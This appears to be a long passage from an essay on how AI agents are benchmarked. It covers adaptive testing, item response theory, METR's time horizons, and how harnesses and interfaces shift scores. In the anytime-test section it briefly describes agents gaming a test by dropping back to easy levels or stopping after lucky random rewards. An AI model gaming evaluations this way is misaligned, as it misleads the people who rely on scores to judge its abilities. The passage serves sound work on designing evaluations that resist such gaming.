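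Lanctot and colleagues found other weaknesses when they tried Nash averaging on their Atari data. The method still needs a common scale, because with raw scores the opponent would put all the weight on Skiing, where every agent has a large negative score. Even with rescaled scores, only four of the 54 games had any weight. After they added human and random players, four games again had all the weight, but only Breakout was one of the original four. On AgentBench, two of eight tasks had all the weight, and GPT-3.5 tied with GPT-4.

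Copies of agents can distort results too. Elo ratings, which come from chess and are also used to rank language models, turn wins and losses into one number per player. In an example by Lanctot and colleagues, one agent beats another 90% of the time, but with ten copies of a third agent in the pool, the ratings predict that it will win only 63% of the time. Lanctot and colleagues want rankings to be immune to copied agents but not to copied tasks, since repeating a task is one way to give it more weight. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) takes the opposite view, that immunity to copies lets evaluators include all their data without curating it.

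Balduzzi and colleagues are right that accidental copies should not change a ranking. But if four-fifths of a company's work is arcade games, the average with four arcade tasks is the relevant one, and Nash averaging would discard the information about how common each kind of work is. Designers can get most of the benefit of Nash averaging by fixing the weight of each kind of task in advance, as in the earlier navigation example. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users of their method no longer decide how to weight the tasks.

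### Passes, partial credit and cost

Many benchmarks for language-model agents score each task 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. All tasks then share the same range, and chance levels are usually close to zero because an agent acting at random will almost never complete a task such as reserving the right train seat. But a pass rate doesn't measure how close the failed attempts came to passing.

*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports both a pass rate and an average score that includes partial credit. The scorer gives each episode a score from 0 to 1 based on the checkpoints the agent reached, and only a 1 counts as a pass. An agent that reached nine of ten equally weighted checkpoints on every task would average 0.9 but have a pass rate of zero. Partial credit can therefore show progress on tasks that are too hard for any agent to finish.

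Partial credit can also reward useless or harmful work. A railway agent that cancels a passenger's old ticket and then fails to book a new one has completed half the steps, but the passenger is worse off than if it had done nothing. The average score alone also doesn't distinguish an agent that completes half its tasks from one that gets halfway through every task.

Averages of continuous scores can hide failures in the same way. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) scores each experiment as a ratio, and a ratio of 1 or more is a pass. An agent that scores 2 on 60% of experiments and 0.5 on the rest averages 1.4, although it fails 40% of the time. The study therefore gives its top grade only when at least 95% of experiments pass. For tasks with several criteria, an experiment passes only if its lowest ratio is at least 1, but its reported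 score is the average of the ratios. An experiment with ratios of 1.8 and 0.6 therefore fails with a score of 1.2.

Some benchmarks also score efficiency relative to people. ARC-AGI-3, for example, compares the number of actions each takes. This separates an agent that understands a task from one that succeeds through long trial and error. But combining success and efficiency in one number can give different agents the same score. Suppose each task is worth the human's number of actions divided by the agent's, with 0 for a failure. An agent that matches the human's number of actions on half the tasks and fails the rest scores 50%, and so does one that finishes every task in twice as many actions as the human. Action counts also leave out how much computing the agent used to choose each action.

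Cost is easier to interpret when it is reported separately, as in *Learn2Play Bench*. Suppose one agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while another costs $0.50 and succeeds 50% of the time. If an employee has to fix each failure at a cost of $20, the first agent is cheaper overall, at $10 per task against $10.50. If a failure costs only $5, the second is cheaper, at $3 against $4. Separate figures don't produce a single ranking, but they let each user do this calculation. To combine them into one score, the benchmark's designers would have to guess what a failure costs.

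## How can difficulty adapt to the agent?

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and every current agent passes the same 60 and fails the same 30. Only the remaining ten affect the ranking. The other 90 show what today's agents can and can't do, but removing them wouldn't change the difference in tasks passed between any two agents.

This is why a fixed benchmark becomes less useful over time even when nothing is wrong with it. As agents improve, they pass the easy tasks every time, and their ranking depends on a shrinking set of hard tasks, some of which may be hard only because their scorers are faulty. Once the best agents pass those too, the benchmark is saturated. Its makers can build a harder one, but there is no obvious way to compare a score of 40% on the new benchmark with 95% on the old one.

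An adaptive test chooses each task based on how the agent did on earlier ones, so it can keep setting tasks that the agent might pass or fail. This requires a rule for choosing the next task and a way to tell how difficult each task is.

### The anytime test

Psychologists have separate tests for infants, adults and other animals because they know roughly what to expect of each. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test for agents about which the examiner knows nothing, including whether they need a microsecond or an hour to act. If examiners chose the difficulty and time limits separately for each agent, the results would not be comparable. The test therefore starts in the same way for every agent and adapts by a fixed rule:

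1. Set the complexity level ξ to 1 and the time per environment τ to 1 microsecond.
2. Choose an environment with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ that the agent has not yet met. It must be balanced and reward-sensitive, as defined earlier. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent act until τ runs out, and record its average reward R, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. Multiply ξ by 1 + R/2, so that good results raise the complexity and bad ones lower it.
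5. Multiply τ by 1.5.
6. Return to step 2. Whenever someone stops the test, the score is the average of all the values of R so far.

An agent at complexity 8 that earns 0.5 moves up to 10. If it then earns −0.4, it goes back to 8. The time limit only grows, and quickly. The 36th environment lasts about 1.5 seconds, and the first 36 together take less than 5 seconds. An agent that needs a full second to act scores 0 in almost all of them, so speed matters a lot in a short test and much less in a long one.

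Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also define a version that counts steps instead of time. An agent that does badly in the timed version and well in the other is slow but capable.

Step 4 also prevents a form of cheating. If every failure lowered the complexity by a fixed amount, an agent could score nearly 1 in an easy environment, fail the next one with a reward of, say, −0.01, and return to the easy level. It would average about 0.5 without ever facing a hard environment. Under step 4, a reward of −0.01 lowers the complexity by only 0.5%, so an agent has to accept large penalties to get back to the easy level.

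Another trick is for an agent to act at random until its average reward happens to be positive and then stop. To discourage this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe drop the most recent rewards in proportion to the time the agent spends idle. If it takes ten actions in the first half of an environment and none in the second half, only the rewards from the first five actions count.

The final score is harder to interpret than the procedure. The agent that alternates between 0.5 and −0.4 averages about 0.05 whether it hovers around complexity 8 or 80. The extra rewards it would earn on the way up to 80 raise the average less and less as the test continues. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect intelligent agents to keep climbing, and regard the level reached only as extra information. If an agent stops climbing, the level it reached seems at least as informative as its average, and evaluators should report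 both.

### The 2011 prototype

In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis supervised by Hernández-Orallo, Insa Cabrera (2011) tried out environments built for this project on people and on Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. Each environment is a network of cells that the agent moves through. Two other figures, Good and Evil, also move through it, leaving traces of positive and negative reward.

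People did not clearly beat Q-learning, although a test of general intelligence should put them far ahead of it. One explanation the researchers gave was that the prototype did not make the environments more complex for those who did well, so it could not find the level at which Q-learning fails and people still succeed. Insa Cabrera's proposals for later versions include better adaptation of complexity, social behaviour in the environments and more reliable results.

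The explanation is plausible, since a table of estimates can be enough in a small network of cells. But adaptation would help only if more complex environments of this kind required abilities that people have and Q-learning lacks. Most of what people know about language, physical objects and one another doesn't help with following traces of reward through an abstract network. The proposal to add social behaviour suggests that the environments themselves also needed to change.

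### Item response theory

The anytime test derives difficulty from theory. Adaptive exams for people usually derive it from the results of earlier test-takers, using item response theory (IRT). Its standard two-parameter form gives the probability that an agent passes a task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises as ability passes b, and exp is the exponential function.

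The amount of information a task carries about an agent's ability, called Fisher information, is a²P(1 − P). It is highest when the outcome is most uncertain. The table shows the values for an agent with θ = 2 and tasks with a = 1.

| Difficulty b | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 0.018 |
| 0 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.105 |
| 6 | 2% | 0.018 |

A task at b = 2 provides about 14 times as much information as one at b = −2 (0.250 against 0.0177). The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Ten tasks at b = 2 give a standard error of about 0.6, while ten at b = −2 give one of about 2.4, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

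The formula also quantifies how benchmarks age as agents improve. Take a benchmark of 100 tasks, all with b = 0 and a = 1. When an agent improves from θ = 0 to θ = 1, its expected score rises from 50 to 73. When a later agent improves by the same amount, from θ = 4 to θ = 5, its expected score rises only from 98 to 99.

*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) applied the usual procedure to language models answering problems from mathematics competitions. Every model first answers the same ten questions, which give a rough estimate of θ. The program then picks the remaining question with the most information at that estimate, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. The most informative question isn't always the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate. If θ is estimated at 1.2, a question with a = 1 and b = 1.5 gives 0.24 units of information, but one with a = 2 and b = 2.5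 gives 0.26, even though the model will probably get it wrong.

### How much can adaptive testing save?

In its review of earlier work, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that choosing questions by Fisher information has cut the number needed by up to 90%. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such system, ATLAS, uses substantially fewer questions and still estimates ability precisely.

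Matching difficulty to ability cannot usually save that much by itself. Suppose a fixed test has 100 tasks spread evenly from b = −4 to b = 4, all with a = 1. For an agent at θ = 2, 44 perfectly matched tasks would provide the same information, a saving of 56%. A saving above 90% is possible if nearly all the fixed tasks are far too easy, as on an ageing benchmark, or if the program can pick tasks with unusually high discrimination. Evaluators may also use fewer tasks by accepting a somewhat larger error, which is reasonable when the full test has thousands of questions and is more precise than necessary.

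Collecting the data for calibration is a bigger obstacle for agents. Before the test can choose tasks, someone has to estimate a and b for each one from many earlier results. Metabench, a shortened test drawn from six benchmarks, used the records of more than 5,000 language models. A 2026 study of adaptive tests of medical knowledge used simulations and 38 models. A single question is quick to run, but an agent's episode may take hours, and a new benchmark has no earlier results.

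*Knowing When to Stop* avoids calibration by keeping all the tasks and deciding during the run when each has enough data. This method saves less when most of the cost comes from the number of tasks, but it suits safety tests, where leaving out a task could mean missing a dangerous failure.

Short tests also give each faulty task more influence. One broken task makes up 0.5% of a 200-task benchmark but 5% of a 20-task adaptive test. Calibration can help find such tasks beforehand. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* notes that Land and Bikel used IRT to flag probable labelling errors and ambiguous questions. A typical warning sign is that strong models fail a task more often than weak ones.

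### What makes a task difficult?

IRT in effect defines difficulty by failure rate. This makes difficulty easy to measure, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that the result depends on who took the test earlier. If every agent used for calibration lacked vision, reading a simple diagram would get a very high difficulty b, and the first agent with vision would appear to have made a very large leap in ability.

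Hernández-Orallo later defined difficulty as the length of the shortest acceptable solution. This definition doesn't depend on a population, but it is impractical for realistic office tasks. The complexity of the environment, which the anytime test uses, is only a rough substitute. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe themselves give the example of Go, which is very hard to play well although its rules are much easier to learn than those of chess.

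A third definition of difficulty is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. Evaluators can measure it without running any agents, and readers can understand "two hours" more easily than b = 1.7. Designers can also add harder tasks later without changing the unit, which they can't do with a percentage score. The weakness of this definition is that people and agents may be slow at different things. For example, a person needs an afternoon to copy 500 figures by hand, which a program can do in less than a second.

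### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the best-known measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the time humans typically take to finish tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people do.

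METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one, two and four hours give two hours. METR tunes the harness on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t:

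P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is the IRT formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon, h, as the ability. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.7, the curve gives a 20% chance of success on 8-hour tasks and an 80% chance on tasks of about 30 minutes, which is its 80% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

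METR's *Desiderata*, written for people who submitted tasks, recommends spreading task difficulty fairly evenly, so that gradual improvement in agents produces gradual improvement in scores. Its ideal task takes a professional 6 to 8 hours, and the maximum is about 40 hours. Designers can make easier versions of a task by supplying guidance or part of the solution.

A task should also have at most one large hard step. If a task has 100 parts and the agent can do 95 but gets stuck early, it fails completely, and its score may jump once it learns to do the part where it got stuck. For the same reason, tasks should be hard in different ways. Under the requirements, tasks should also have no published solutions and be scored automatically from 0 to 1, with a very competent agent scoring above 0.9 and a very incompetent one below 0.1.

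### Where the estimates stand in late 2026

METR's original suite soon became too easy, so METR (2026) expanded it from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* called even the expanded suite nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end of the interval can be very high when agents pass nearly all the tasks, because the data no longer show the task length at which their success rate falls to half. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

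The update of 20 November extends the range with a new suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that capabilities are rising quickly and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A working week is roughly the 40 hours that METR once set as the upper limit for a single task in its requirements.

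Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because timing three experts on one 40-hour task could take 120 hours of skilled work. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in human times matter in METR's earlier data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the time between doublings unchanged, but errors that are larger for long tasks than for short ones can distort the trend as well.

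It is unclear whether the human times are too short or too long. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because the people who finish a hard task tend to be the faster ones. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its testers know less about the context than someone who does the work every day.

A doubling of the horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used IRT to reanalyse results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

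Time horizons apply to the kind of work in the suite, which is mostly self-contained programming, machine learning and cybersecurity with clear criteria for success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies, and finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long as those for real work. The real-work horizons are estimated at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because Naam derived the longer horizons from a separate index of benchmark scores and some of the companies'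 tasks may have been impossible. But a gap this large is good reason not to assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can replace an employee for a week.

### Generated tasks and stronger opponents

Writing ever longer tasks by hand is slow, so designers would like a program to generate harder ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe several families of environments that the anytime test could use. In the simplest, the agent sees n cups, each black or white, and has a button to switch the colour of each one. The environment also switches one cup per step. The agent earns 1 when all the cups are white and −1 when all are black, and the complexity is n.

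A designer can make n as large as she likes, but the rule "press the button of any black cup" works at every level. An agent that has found this rule would keep passing levels without learning anything more. Raising n would only make the test more tedious, much like METR's example of 1,000 one-hour maths problems, which METR counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

Another family is more demanding. Good and Evil each move around a 9 × 9 grid by repeating a fixed path, and the reward at each step is

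r = 1/(d(Good) + 1) − 1/(d(Evil) + 1)

where d is the agent's distance from each. Standing on Good with Evil three cells away earns 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If Good always moves left, the agent only has to find it once and then move left too. If Good follows a path of 12 different moves, the agent has to work out and remember a longer pattern, so the higher level requires something that the lower one did not.

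Designers can check whether higher levels are just more tedious by training or tuning an agent on low levels and testing it on high ones. If the agent succeeds without changing its method, the higher levels mostly add length. Length can still matter, because an agent that makes a mistake once in 100 steps will fail most tasks of 1,000 steps. But the makers of a benchmark that raises difficulty this way should say that it measures reliability.

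Opponents can also supply difficulty, since a game gets harder when the other player improves. The Elo rating formula has the same form as IRT, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty parameter b. An agent wins about half its games against equally rated opponents, and these games give the most information about its ability. The test has no fixed ceiling as long as someone can train a stronger opponent.

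Win rate alone doesn't show progress when opponents improve too. If an agent and an equally rated opponent both gain 200 Elo points, the agent still wins half its games. Evaluators therefore need to keep some old opponents unchanged. The improved agent should win about 76% of its games against the earlier version of its opponent. A rising rating is still evidence only of skill at that game, and possibly only against opponents that play in similar ways.

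Raising difficulty to stay ahead of machines can also make a test harder for people. CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs, are an example. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, who describe how designers distorted the letters further each time programs learned to read them, expected that people would eventually need several attempts. A benchmark that compares agents with people should therefore test people on the new levels too.

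### Comparing agents that took different tests

Raw pass rates from an adaptive test are a poor measure of ability because agents get tasks of different difficulty. Suppose agents X and Y each pass 12 of 20 tasks, but X's tasks all have difficulty b = 3 and Y's all have b = 1. With discrimination a = 1, the ability estimates are about 3.4 for X and 1.4 for Y, so X is far ahead despite the equal pass rates. This comparison is fair if the difficulties are right for both agents. But if Y's developers have trained it on material that makes the harder tasks easy for it, difficulties calibrated on older agents will be wrong for Y. Evaluators can check for this by also giving every agent the same small set of tasks, though this gives up some of the savings from adaptive testing.

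A more basic problem is that using a single b assumes tasks have the same order of difficulty for all agents. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, show that this assumption can be far from true when difficulty is measured by human time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was near 50%, but the outcome was close to certain for most individual tasks, so something other than human time determined which ones it could do.

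Adaptive testing can hide such differences because it avoids tasks that look too easy. Suppose the railway agent has an estimated ability of 2 but mishandles every journey that runs past midnight. Most of those bookings are simple, at around b = −2, so an adaptive test would rarely include one. The model predicts that the agent will succeed on 98% of tasks this easy. If the evaluator adds 20 of them at random and the agent fails six, the prediction is clearly wrong, since it implies about a one-in-a-million chance of that many failures. Twenty easy tasks are cheap to run, and a company about to sell train tickets with the agent may care more about those six failures than about a precise value of θ.

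## Does the interface give every agent the same test?

Kate Allatt once had locked-in syndrome, and the people around her assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) use her case to show that a test can miss an ability completely if it doesn't suit the subject's way of communicating. They propose that a test for very different subjects should keep the task exactly the same and adapt the interface to each subject, without adding or hiding information about the task.

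In the railway test, one agent could get the available seats as a typed list and another as a picture of the carriage. This is fair if both show the same seats. It is unfair if the list also marks the seats that meet the passenger's conditions, because that gives away part of the solution, or if the picture leaves out the fares, because they are part of the problem.

Giving every agent the same information is not quite enough, because some formats take more work to use than others. An encrypted seat list contains everything the plain one does, but an agent might spend most of its effort decoding it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo show an exercise from the 2011 prototype both as a string of characters and as a picture, and expect people to do much better with the picture.

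They therefore define an agent's score as its best result over the possible interfaces:

score(π) = max over i of S(π, i)

where S(π, i) is the result of agent π with interface i. An agent that completes 40% of bookings by mouse and 75% by typed calls scores 75%. This can underestimate an agent, since a better interface may remain untried. It can also overestimate one if a long search ends up training it, though evaluators can often prevent this by resetting an AI agent between trials. Luck can also inflate the best of several results, as with repeated submissions to a private test, so evaluators should choose the interface on one set of tasks and score the agent on another.

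### Clicks, messages and shell commands

Most benchmarks offer only one interface. The blog post *Ready For General Agents?* gives three examples: agents send chat messages in Tau-Bench, click a mouse in WebArena, and enter shell commands in Terminal-Bench.

Some benchmarks also keep part of the task in the wrong place. Tau-Bench's key instructions appear only in the prompt of its reference agent, the example agent that comes with the benchmark. The instruction to follow the company's policy is part of the task, but the rules that require valid JSON (a structured text format) and forbid sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn are assumptions about one kind of agent. Developers who replace the whole prompt may lose the policy instruction, while those who keep the prompt impose its format on agents that work differently, for example by writing programs.

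SWE-bench has the opposite problem. It supplies the software issue but no standard instructions on what form the solution should take or how the benchmark will check it. Developers have to write their own, so two agents may receive different information about the same task.

A common standard would not automatically solve this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside software, has separate channels for tools, for documents and other data, and for prompt templates. According to the post, Claude Code could use the first two, but Codex CLI could use only tools. So if a benchmark had published its rules as an MCP document, Codex CLI could not have read them there.

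### Five levels of evaluation

The post sorts existing evaluations into five levels:

1. **Skills.** A model answers a text prompt, with no environment to act in. GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, is an example.
2. **Single environments.** An agent acts in an interactive environment that has its own set-up, as in Tau-Bench or WebArena.
3. **Many benchmarks, many models.** One system runs several benchmarks and lets evaluators swap the model, but each benchmark keeps its own agent. The post puts the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) here.
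4. **A shared protocol.** The same agent can work in many environments if it uses a prescribed kind of interface. The post's examples are BrowserGym, for web browsers, and Harbor, for command lines.
5. **General agents.** Any agent can work in any environment in its own way. The post describes this level as missing.

HAL is slightly more general than its place suggests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. To take part, an agent needs only a Python function that accepts a task and returns its responses. Most benchmarks used specialised harnesses, but one "Generalist" agent ran on three of the nine benchmarks, where the tasks were reproducing scientific papers, repairing software and serving airline customers.

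Harbor's main advantage is reducing the work of connecting agents to benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports support for 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Connecting every pair separately would take at least 1,760 integrations. With Harbor, each agent and each benchmark needs only one integration, or about 102 in total.

According to the post, Harbor's command-line protocol prevents agents such as Claude Code from being tested as intended. Shi and colleagues have since run Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in Harbor, each with its own harness, so this criticism is at least partly out of date.

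The conditions are still not equal, because Harbor has to install these agents inside the isolated system it creates for each task. Its own agent, Terminus-2, needs only a working shell. On *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, installed agents had error rates of 4.5–21.5%, compared with 3.5–5.5% for Terminus-2, mainly because installation failed on some systems before the agents had seen the task.

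A faulty connection can also make a task impossible for every agent. In the GAIA2 benchmark, events happen while the agent works. In the four tasks that human reviewers examined, Harbor's version never triggered the events the scorer was waiting for, so every attempt timed out.

*AgentCompass* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the fifth level. It treats the benchmark, the harness and the computer system as separate parts, and can pair any of its 20 or so benchmarks with any compatible harness, including Claude Code and Codex. The need for compatibility is an important limit. In the main experiment, only three of eight benchmarks ran in two harnesses, and the customer-service benchmark kept its official set-up.

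It is therefore now possible to run the same complete agent across different benchmarks. But the fifth level, as the post's abstract defines it, must also measure how well agents work in unfamiliar settings. That measurement still seems to be missing, because Harbor and AgentCompass mostly import public benchmarks, which developers may already have used to train or tune their agents.

### Seven benchmarks in one harness

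In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the benchmarks' own harnesses with a single shared one. They adapted seven benchmarks covering 24 domains, such as databases, web shopping and airline service, and ran 15 models more than 400,000 times.

They first separated each benchmark into instructions, tools and an environment. The shared harness then gave every model the same general prompt, tool-calling format and 20-step limit. Each attempt began with a fresh copy of the environment, and success was judged by the benchmark's original criteria.

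Zhu and colleagues compared two models' new scores on six of the benchmarks with the scores originally reported, making 46 comparisons across 23 domains. Scores rose in 24 and fell in 22, and the median change, up or down, was about 16 percentage points. The average change was close to zero, so the shared harness was not consistently easier or harder. Llama-2-70B's score on web shopping rose from 5.6% to 54.9%, while Llama-3.1-70B's score on research tasks fell from 80.8% to 33.3%.

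The most striking result was a reversal on Tau-Bench Retail, in which agents handle requests from a shop's customers.

| Tau-Bench domain | Original: GPT-4o / GPT-3.5-Turbo | UniACE: GPT-4o / GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61.2% / 20.0% | 28.7% / 55.7% |
| Airline | 35.2% / 10.8% | 44.0% / 38.0% |

Zhu and colleagues read some of the runs and suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo more often produced short tool calls that the harness could execute directly. GPT-4o wrote more, which delayed its calls or broke the required format.

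The seventh benchmark tests safety, and both models compared on it looked less safe in the new harness. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 31.2% to 21.0% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 37.3% to 22.9%, probably because more of their tool calls worked. Formatting errors can make a model look safer than it is by causing its harmful actions to fail.

A single web-search question shows how a harness can affect the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to name the headmistress of the school once attended by the coach of the most successful Olympic women's football team. It had the same search tools in both harnesses. In the benchmark's own harness, it found the coach's name but answered "I do not know" after three steps, using the exact wording its prompt supplied for such cases. In UniACE, whose prompt includes a worked example of repeated searches, it kept going and found the right answer. UniACE's harness wasn't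 neutral either, because its example also hints at a strategy, which the post's checklist would forbid.

### What might explain the reversal?

Besides changing the harness, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt the tools and environments, and replaced live websites with saved pages in some tests. The switch to saved pages accounts for most of one large gain. Qwen3-30B-A3B's web-search score rose from 22.5% to 24.5% with the new harness on the live web, then to 59.0% with saved pages. Tau-Bench doesn't use the web, but its new version has a rewritten prompt for the simulated customer, which may have affected the two models differently.

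The 20-step limit is a less likely explanation, since GPT-4o averaged only 9.5 steps in the retail tasks and GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 8.5. The limit probably did hold back some newer models, though. Running out of steps accounted for 32.4% of the failure causes assigned to GPT-5-mini and 24.5% of those assigned to DeepSeek-V3.2.

UniACE's choice of harness seems more important. In its retail tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55.7%, also beating the much newer DeepSeek-V3.2 (41.7%), Qwen3-235B (31.3%) and Gemini 3 Flash (24.4%). GPT-3.5-Turbo is unlikely to be better than all three at customer service, so the result probably reflects how well each model suits this harness and this version of the task. A second shared harness would help to show whether the new ranking is any more meaningful than the old one, but UniACE has only one.

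The age of the models may matter too. Zhu and colleagues note that models with no special training in calling tools, such as Llama-2-70B, make more formatting errors. Newer models might cope better with an unfamiliar format, and some evidence supports this. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 research and development tasks under three harness settings. The models finished in the same order each time, and no model's best-of-three score varied by more than 0.035 between settings.

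But recent models can still swap ranks when the harness changes. In *AgentCompass*, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-bench Pro by 50.0% to 39.3% with the Mini-SWE-agent harness, but lost by 41.8% to 45.7% with OpenHands (all averages of three runs). *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In a harness called DSH, a GPT model scored 33 out of 63 and a Claude model 22, the reverse of their order elsewhere. That gap is about two standard errors, so on its own it could be partly luck.

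It is also unclear whether more capable models are less sensitive to their harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Stronger models varied less between harnesses when the measure was a score of at least 0.8 on a task (a correlation of −0.73), but not when it was full credit (+0.16). With only ten models, these correlations are rough.

The model usually matters more than the harness. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in Terminus-2 and in its developer's own harness, and found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses (0.451 against 0.087). But the models included small ones such as GPT-5-nano, which widens the range between models, and a difference of 0.087 could easily change the order of two leading models. Zhang and colleagues, whose four-by-four comparison of models and harnesses appeared earlier,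 also warn that opposite effects on different benchmarks can cancel out in an average.

### A fixed harness or a complete agent?

Researchers comparing models have a good reason to hold the harness fixed. If one model has web search and another doesn't, the difference in their scores is weak evidence of how the models themselves compare. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark, uses Terminus-2 for every model so that they all get the same prompt and tools. UniACE applies the same idea across benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues claim only to have made the harness an explicit condition of the test, not to have removed its effect.

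*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues, by contrast, that a score is well defined only as a measure of the complete agent, though people also read it as a fact about the model or about progress in the field. Its example is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. A company that buys Claude Code will use the complete product, so the second figure is more relevant to it.

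A fixed harness also gives every model the same restrictions, which may affect some models more than others. On Harbor-Index, a selection of 82 difficult tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 scored higher in both comparisons, but its lead was about twice as large with the developers' own harnesses. Shi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Terminus-2's lack of built-in image and web tools. Without those tools, a model may have the skills that some tasks require but be unable to use them easily.

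When a benchmark tests complete agents, a high score may come from the model, from a well-designed harness or from help written for that particular benchmark. The score also depends on how the harness connects to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. *Finding the Right Fit* found that a model's native harness did not consistently give it the highest score, so an agent's usual form isn't necessarily its best.

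The right method depends on the decision someone has to make, and no single number can serve every decision. Suppose model A scores 70% in one harness and 40% in another, while model B scores 60% and 58%. A company that can choose any pairing should pick A in the first harness, but a company that already uses the second harness should pick B. A developer who doesn't yet know which harness customers will use may also prefer B, because its average is higher (59% against 55%) and its results vary less.

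It would therefore be better to test each model in several harnesses, test complete agents as their developers supply them, and publish every result. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), for example, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next ranked first of four models at following the conduct rules in banking cases when a reviewer checked its work (93.6% of cases), but last when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed no clear difference across five harnesses. The ranges for neighbouring models overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but a bank considering the Qwen model would want to know about the 11-point drop.

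The main obstacle is cost. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on computing to test 16 model-harness pairings across 54 benchmarks. Evaluators with less money could run all the models in one harness and repeat a sample of the tasks in two or three others, which would at least show whether the ranking changes with the harness.

### Learning an unfamiliar interface

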